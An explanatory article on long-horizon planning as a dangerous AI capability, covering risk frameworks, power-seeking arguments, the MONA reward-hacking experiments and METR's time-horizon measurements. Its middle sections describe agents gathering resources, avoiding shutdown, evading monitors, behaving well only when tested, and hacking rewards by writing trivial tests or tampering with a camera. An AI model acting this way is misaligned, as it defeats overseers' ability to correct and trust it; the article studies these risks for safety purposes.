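# Long-horizon planning as a dangerous capability in AI risk assessment

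## What long-horizon planning is and who lists it as dangerous

In discussions of AI risk, long-horizon planning is the ability to make, carry out and revise plans with many interdependent steps, usually over a long time. Since 2023, researchers and regulators have counted it among the dangerous capabilities of AI models, meaning those that could contribute to extreme harm if someone misuses the model or if the model is misaligned (pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes it in the best-known early list of these capabilities, drawn up by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research institutes. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for the companies that build the most advanced models also lists planning.

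Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test both a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), because a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The two are easy to confuse when it comes to planning. Being able to work through a plan of two hundred steps is a capability, whereas adopting long-term goals different from those the developer or user supplied is a propensity. Shevlane and colleagues include the latter among the behaviours that alignment tests should look for.

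Planning also matters more once a model can act. When a chatbot writes a plan, a person has to carry it out and may notice a bad step. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. With capable agents, people worry most about loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Planning could contribute to this because a misaligned agent might spread a harmful project over many steps that each look innocent.

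### The definition, taken apart

The entry on planning in the 2023 list is a few sentences long and has four parts. The example of a family fitting a new kitchen in an old house illustrates them.

The steps in a long-horizon plan depend on one another. In a kitchen renovation, the electrician has to run the cables before the plasterer closes the wall, and nobody can measure for the stone worktop until the cupboards are in. A measuring mistake in the first week comes to light in the sixth, when it is expensive to fix. Shevlane and colleagues write of plans "unfolding over long time horizons (or at least involving many interdependent steps)". The dependence between steps is essential. Long duration usually accompanies it but isn't required, since a model may finish in an afternoon a chain of work that would take a person a month.

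The planning has to work within and across many domains. Renovating a kitchen takes some knowledge of plumbing, budgets and building rules, and some skill in persuading a busy electrician to come on the right day. A chess program plans deeply but only in one domain, so it would not meet this part of the definition.

The next element is sensible adaptation to "unexpected obstacles or adversaries". A builder who bills for work he hasn't done is an adversary, and he is harder to plan around than an obstacle such as a rotten floor joist because he reacts to what the family does. Adversaries matter more for risk assessment. Anyone attempting large-scale harm can expect people to try to stop them, so a plan that works only if nobody resists poses little threat.

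Finally, the ability has to carry over to new settings without relying heavily on trial and error. This requirement excludes a system that masters one game by playing it millions of times. The exclusion makes sense because a failed cyberattack or escape attempt tends to alert the defenders, which leaves few chances to practice in the real world.

The definition sets no threshold for the number of steps or the rate of success, so two evaluators could apply it to the same model and disagree. Later work has tried to quantify a similar capability, most prominently through the "time horizon" of the evaluation organisation METR, which measures an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete.

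### One of nine, and a rule about combinations

Long-horizon planning is sixth on the list of nine dangerous capabilities. The others are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and keeping itself running elsewhere). The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

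Most of the other capabilities on the list are offensive abilities, useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and situational awareness would help a misaligned model evade oversight. Planning does neither by itself, but it is part of several of the other entries. The description of political strategy explicitly includes "planning". Self-proliferation, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, could involve earning money, using it to rent computing power, and then operating a large number of other AI systems, a sequence that is itself a long-horizon plan.

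Under the paper's rule for reading the list, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of this assumption, a developer can't dismiss a model's capabilities just because the model seems well behaved. To deploy a highly dangerous model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

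The rule also applies to a model's whole set of capabilities, not to each one separately. According to the paper, the riskiest cases will probably combine several dangerous capabilities. A superb planner that knew nothing about computer security, could not deceive anyone and had no route to weapons would probably not meet the test, but it might if it also had strong hacking skills. Planning therefore counts only in combination with other capabilities, and the paper does not specify which combinations are the most dangerous.

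### Planning in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that concerns planning. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations.

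Appendix 1.3.1 of the chapter lists 14 model capabilities that the drafters treat as potential systemic risk sources. Item 7 is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The glossary defines a systemic risk source as a factor that alone or together with others might give rise to systemic risk, which is a weaker label than "dangerous capability". Item 7 is broader than the 2023 entry because it includes forecasting and strategising, and vaguer because the glossary defines none of the three terms. Some of what Shevlane and colleagues included in planning appears on the EU list under operating autonomously (item 5) and adaptively learning new tasks (item 6). Propensities such as misalignment and "power-seeking" are in a separate list.

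The Code links item 7, on planning, to loss of control only indirectly. Loss of control is one of four risks that Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code states that these four were chosen taking into account the sources in Appendix 1.3, which include planning. But its definition of loss of control omits planning from the list of things such risks may emerge from, which are misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. The Code therefore supports the claim that planning is one of the factors a provider should consider when looking for systemic risks, but not the stronger claim that long-horizon planning leads to loss of control.

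Suppose a signatory has trained a model that can work alone on software projects for days. Its duties would run roughly as follows.

1. **Identify the risks.** Loss of control goes on the list automatically. For risks beyond the four named ones, the provider has to analyse their possible sources, and here item 7 has its most direct use: long plans might point to a danger that nobody has yet named.
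2. **Write scenarios.** For each risk the provider describes how it might come about, for instance how an agent with a week of unsupervised work could weaken the system that monitors it.
3. **Evaluate the model.** The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended ones. Testers must give the model tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. That matters a good deal for planning, since a model without its tools may look like a poor planner. Outside evaluators normally have to test it as well.
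4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** For the four named risks the provider must set measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin, among other things for improvements in capability after the assessment. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has made it so, which can mean holding the model back or withdrawing it.

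No step in this sequence requires a signatory to test planning itself. A provider could satisfy the Code by evaluating autonomy or software engineering and treating planning as covered. Whether that is enough depends on how well those tests capture the four parts of the 2023 definition, especially the part about adversaries.

The obligations behind the Code have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers enforce the Act, so they also apply to companies that never signed the Code. Providers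 of the most advanced models have to address loss of human control whether or not they signed, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The two figures may not count exactly the same posts, but the gap is wide. Tests of long tasks are slow and laborious, so a small regulator will probably have to rely on reports from providers and their outside evaluators.

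### How OpenAI treats it

OpenAI has two public documents that bear on planning. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The second version, from April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories" with firm thresholds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Planning appears one level below these, in the "Research Categories", as Long-range Autonomy.

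OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out "a long-horizon sequence of actions" sufficient for a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. This is narrower than the 2023 definition because the plan has to be good enough to do a specified kind of harm, so planning a kitchen or a year of honest research would not count. In the first version of the framework, the ability was part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split that category in 2025 and made self-improvement a Tracked Category, but not long-range autonomy, on the ground that its threat models for the latter were not yet mature enough.

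If a model with long-range autonomy has also reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. This is close to Shevlane and colleagues' rule, since both count planning when it is combined with a capability that can do damage directly.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was writing a third version of the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, it was still applying the existing version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had become the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step". The first half of the condition has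 therefore been met, and how far such a model can plan is now a practical question for OpenAI.

OpenAI's newer document, the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, also serves as the company's public summary under the EU Code. It does set tiers for something like planning, as part of loss of control. Each tier combines an ability to complete long tasks with an ability to avoid detection.

| Tier | Getting work done | Escaping notice |
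|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outdoes the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

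One example OpenAI gives for the third tier is a model that avoids detection while following "detailed, multi-step plans". It makes sense to pair the two, since a long plan carried out in plain view is much easier to stop. But the tiers are loosely defined for something that should be measurable under the Code. It is unclear how long an "extended" period is, or which tier fits a model that works at a tier 3 level but hides its actions only at a tier 1 level. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

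### Is planning too general to count as dangerous?

In their 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues explain that they leave out many "generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text. Planning is surely generically useful too. People need it to run a hospital or write a thesis, and a customer who pays for an agent is paying in large part for its ability to plan. By the paper's own criterion, it seems that planning should also have been left out, and Shevlane and colleagues don't say why they included it.

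The EU's list avoids the difficulty because it doesn't use that criterion. Its 14 capabilities include very general ones, such as tool use and the processing of images and sound, and the label "potential systemic risk source" is modest enough to fit them. This keeps the list consistent, but a list that long gives little guidance on which capabilities to examine first.

A better defence starts from what a harmful actor can get elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks. People who misuse a model can often do the planning themselves. A terrorist group, for example, can make its own plan and ask the model only for the technical steps. A misaligned model acting against its users' wishes can't rely on them to plan for it. It could hire people or enlist other systems, but organising them in secret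 would itself take long-horizon planning. Planning may therefore be the hardest capability for a misaligned model to get from others, so a model's weakness at it would be a real protection against misalignment.

OpenAI's framework applies the same idea to safeguards. It has a Research Category partly because a capability may cause no direct risk but still undermine the safeguards against other risks as it advances. OpenAI also lists claims that could show a deployment is safe from a misaligned model, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, including harmful ones. That claim fails as planning improves, whereas better reading removes no comparable argument for safety. The developer then has to rely on the model's alignment, on oversight, or on limits to what the model can access, all of which are harder to establish than incompetence.

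The objection does rule out a threshold based on planning alone, which would catch nearly every agent worth buying and fail to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. But planning is still worth monitoring because it determines how much harm a model's other capabilities could do without human help, and which arguments for the model's safety a developer can still make.

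## How long-horizon planning could contribute to loss of control

The usual argument that long-horizon planning could lead to loss of control rests on instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any final goal. Making money is such a subgoal for people, who want very different things from life but can nearly all use more money. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that sufficiently capable and strategic AI planners would by default have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives.

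1. An AI system has a goal, which may come from a developer, a user or the training process.
2. The system can compare outcomes that lie far in the future, and it chooses its actions accordingly.
3. Some actions that do nothing for the goal today then become worthwhile because they help later. Examples are acquiring money or computing power, and making sure that nobody switches the system off.
4. People may object to these actions, in which case people are among the obstacles that a good plan has to deal with.

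An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without malice or a survival instinct. If it is told to keep a website running for a year, it can't do that once it is off. Carlsmith contrasts ordinary accidents with power-seeking agents, which would actively work against the people trying to contain them. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

### A worked example

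The length of the planning horizon matters at the second step. The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. An agent can earn 1 point per step from the start, or it can spend 10 steps earning nothing while it gathers resources and then earn 2 points per step. If it counts rewards over the next H steps, the first course yields H points and the detour yields 2(H − 10). The detour wins only if

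2(H − 10) > H, which means H > 20.

With a horizon of 15 steps, the agent earns more by staying where it is (15 points) than by taking the detour (10 points), but with a horizon of 30 steps, the detour earns more (40 points to 30).

Many systems discount the future instead of having a sharp cut-off, multiplying a reward t steps away by g^t, where g is between 0 and 1. Over an unlimited future, staying put is worth 1/(1 − g) and the detour is worth 2g^10/(1 − g). The detour is therefore worth more only if 2g^10 > 1, or g is greater than about 0.933. At that value, a point ten steps away is worth half a point now, which cancels the doubled income.

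The agent's goal of collecting points stays the same, but looking further ahead is enough to turn gathering resources from a waste of time into its best option. Similarly, an agent that counts only the next 15 steps loses nothing if someone plans to switch it off at step 16.

The example assumes that the detour exists, that the agent knows about it, that it succeeds every time without anyone interfering, and that the agent really chooses by adding up rewards. A long horizon also favours harmless investments as much as harmful ones, since the agent could just as well spend the ten steps reading the manual. The calculation explains why a far-sighted agent would gather resources, but not why it would do so against people's wishes. For that, the agent must also be misaligned or have a badly chosen goal.

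### Carlsmith's condition

Carlsmith calls the relevant ability "agentic planning", which means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. One of his standard examples is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The system must use the plan for its own objectives, so a language model that only writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify. Unlike the 2023 definition by Shevlane and colleagues, Carlsmith's doesn't require the plan to be long.

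In Carlsmith's account, a dangerous system needs two properties besides agentic planning. The first is "strategic awareness", meaning that the system models the world well enough to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, meets the planning condition but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. The second is that the system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.

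These three properties make up only the first of the argument's six premises. Later premises concern whether developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, how hard it will be to avoid unintended power-seeking, and whether people will fail to correct it. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He describes the original estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

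### Why testing may not settle the matter

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn that some AI systems cannot be safely tested. An obvious way to test whether a capable planner would escape human control is to give it the chance to do so. They are concerned with "long-term planning agents". The host of a September 2024 Center for AI Policy interview with the paper's first author, Michael Cohen, gave its definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

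Testing whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape poses a dilemma. If the opportunity is real, the agent may succeed, and the test will have caused a disaster. If the opportunity is fake, the result is informative only if the agent can't tell, because an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well so that it gets deployed. Cohen adds that the method could fail without warning, since fake opportunities might work on weaker agents for years, and in hundreds of papers, before the first agent recognised them as fake.

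Cohen argues that a very advanced reinforcement learning agent, which learns from numerical rewards for its actions, would have a reason to escape. Such an agent would be very good at maximising reward, and truly maximising it requires removing anything that might interrupt it. This argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and be able to experiment with its own reward signal with little downside. A successful takeover must be possible. The agent must also not rule out in advance that seizing control of the signal would count as success. This last assumption is open to dispute. Cohen says that it is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody knows what in human development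 explains the difference. A trained AI system might resemble humans in this respect, although Cohen doesn't expect it to.

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on the production of such agents. In the interview, Cohen describes how a ban might work. Regulators would list capabilities that indicate an agent could escape control, estimate the computing power and training needed to reach them, and forbid developers from building long-term planning agents above that level. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the rules once researchers could verify that an advanced planner was safe. He accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems as well. *AI Agents Should be Regulated (2025)* instead proposes basing regulation on how autonomously agents operate.

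The dilemma is a strong objection to relying only on how an agent behaves in tests. It is a weaker objection to measuring what an agent can do, since finding out how long a software task it can finish doesn't require giving it a chance to escape.

### When a person supplies the goal

A long plan can also do great harm when the model does exactly what its user wants. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) note in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that malicious actors may give a system harmful goals on purpose, and that developers may do so by accident. In deliberate misuse, a person chooses the target and the model carries out the operation, perhaps over weeks, dealing with setbacks as they arise.

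A long criminal operation has usually needed several skilled people, any of whom might refuse, quarrel or go to the police. An agent that can keep working alone removes much of that difficulty by supplying the labour itself. This risk does not depend on the model developing instrumental subgoals. Making models more obedient to users would not help, because the attacker needs an obedient model. Refusals, limits on access and stronger defences at the target would help more.

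Misuse becomes loss of control only if nobody can call the operation off, including the attacker who started it.

### Planning ability without long-term goals

One objection is that the argument's first step doesn't follow from its second, because planning is a capability and having long-term goals is a propensity. Carlsmith accepts the distinction. A planner in his sense need not have long-term or constant objectives, or any objective between tasks. AlphaGo, for example, plans to win the current game and has no objective after it ends.

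An agent can get long-term goals from its users or its training. A company that asks an agent to raise its profits over the next year has given it a one-year goal, whatever goals it had before. Training may also instill such goals. A participant in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects the danger to grow as training relies more on outcomes and measures them over longer periods. An extreme case would be a system trained on something like a company's share price over several years.

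In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as a hybrid whose strength came from imitating human text, with rather weak reinforcement learning on top. Such a system may plan well because it imitates people who do, without having learned to maximise anything over the long term. Planning ability alone therefore does not show that a system is a long-term maximiser, but this gives less reassurance about systems whose training rewards distant results.

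### People who can interrupt the plan

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to viewing AI as something like a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping human control. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, they expect the economic and social effects to arrive slowly and control to remain mainly with people and organisations. A growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. On this view, an AI carrying out a dangerous long-term plan would have to avoid detection by many people whose job is to notice such plans.

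Interruption can leave even a very patient agent with nothing to gain from a harmful plan. In the worked example, suppose people stop the detour half the time, and an agent they stop earns nothing. The detour's expected total is then H − 10, which is less than the H the agent would earn without it, however far ahead the agent looks. If people stop the detour only a quarter of the time, it has the higher expected total once H exceeds 30.

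But the same calculation gives the agent a reason to make interruption less likely, which is the fourth step of the argument. Whether institutions are enough depends on whether they can still detect and stop a plan as agents become more capable and companies hand over more of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is partly a prediction that institutions will keep this ability. Their case is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges this while defending their position, and proposes making society more resilient to attacks.

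### Shortening the horizon in training

Developers could also intervene at the second step. If a harmful detour increases reward only after more than 20 steps, they could train the system so that nothing that far ahead affects its reward. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only rewards from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. He concedes that such an agent would be too isolated for some commercial uses.

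At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a less restrictive method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that raise the sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. MONA counts only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. In the worked example, training would favour the detour only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

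The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings.

- **Coding.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, in ten training runs per method. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.
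- **Loans.** The same kind of model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, in five runs per method. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and the best possible average score without using it was 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored higher, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality.
- **Gridworld.** In a simple game on a four-by-four board, an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by interfering with a camera. A one-step agent did not learn to interfere. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, interference became more common.

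The gridworld result is closest to the worked example because the researchers varied the horizon itself. The language-model experiments are more realistic, but each episode had only two steps, far short of a plan lasting weeks. The researchers had also told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that looked like a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved. They prove that MONA loses nothing with ideal approval, but in the gridworld, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was poorer. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and multi-step hacking returned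 in the loan setting when they based approval on simulated outcomes.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens in the gridworld without a perfect overseer. The first two rows below come from the original team's released data. For the third, Heath trained simple classifiers to provide the approval.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
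| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack. Heath's runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Most configurations had only one run. Longer training might restore the agent's competence or bring the hacking back.

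Even if MONA succeeded, the system would still have some ability to plan. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system trained myopically can still act coherently over long periods, much as a model trained to predict the next word can write a whole paragraph. MONA removes one incentive for a system to learn harmful long-term plans, but it would do little to stop a user from asking for one.

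## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures an ability closely related to long-horizon planning. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such tasks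 have the interdependent steps described in the 2023 definition, which is the main reason for treating the horizon as evidence about planning.

### From tasks to a curve

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They range in length from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria, so that a program can score the result.

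METR then times people on the tasks. It hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of a single slow attempt. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

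The people METR hires start each task unfamiliar with the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overstate how long the same work would take a professional who already knew the project.

Next, METR sets the model up as an agent. After adjusting this setup on a small separate set of tasks, METR runs the agent on every task in the main suite, usually six or eight times. Each run either passes or fails. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and staff review to find runs that the agent may have passed by cheating, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the result. The whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

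METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time to set against it. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two is the same size step as going from eight hours to sixteen. METR chooses the h and b that make the agent's results most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

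### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the LessWrong forum. Those two points determine the whole curve. At 25 minutes p is 0.8, which means that the exponential term equals one quarter, and so

b × (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4

b = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565.

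A task that takes a person 8 hours (480 minutes) is about 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes. The exponential term is exp(0.565 × 1.81), or about 2.78, so p is 1/3.78, or about 26%. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 9% chance of completing a 40-hour one. The chance of success declines gradually, so an agent will sometimes complete tasks several times longer than its horizon.

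The predicted 50% success rate for tasks near the horizon is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This affects how much repeated attempts help. Five independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but retrying is much less useful on a task that the agent always fails.

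### From fifty minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. The best models at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

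By the end of 2025, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval that extended to 21 hours. The interval was this wide because the suite had too few hard tasks for METR to set a precise upper limit. In January 2026 METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to about 12 hours.

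The new suite also changed the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of this apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. Although GPT-5 itself didn't change, its new horizon would raise its predicted success on an 8-hour task from 26% to 34% if the slope of its curve stayed the same.

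Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, has a measured 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. This figure reflects a correction made in March 2026. METR (2026) explains in a research note on its modelling assumptions that the fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep curves. This made the curves flatter, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent results by up to 20%.

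Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. She still concluded that her forecasts had been too cautious. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40.

By then the strongest models could do almost everything in the suite, which METR described as nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

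METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks on which models did less well. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

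These figures are roughly consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and the two publications are 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 3.6 months on average. At the original seven-month pace, it would have reached only about six hours.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so modest differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth.

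| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November figure shows faster progress than the January estimate for models since 2023, but slower progress than the January estimate for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no sign of a return to a seven-month doubling time.

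### How far to trust a single horizon

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. It estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals often range from half the estimate to double it.

A few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon, as happened with Opus 4.6. When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on four of these tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time.

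One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained the model on these tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. METR found the scores plausible because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation work. Keeping the other tasks private makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in advance, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answers. METR designed most of its tasks to be checkable in the same way, so the trend probably partly reflects what developers have chosen to train for.

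The human times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR calculates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest likely include several whose times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

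METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times without noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons might be about 30% too high, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0 to 60%. A simpler test, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

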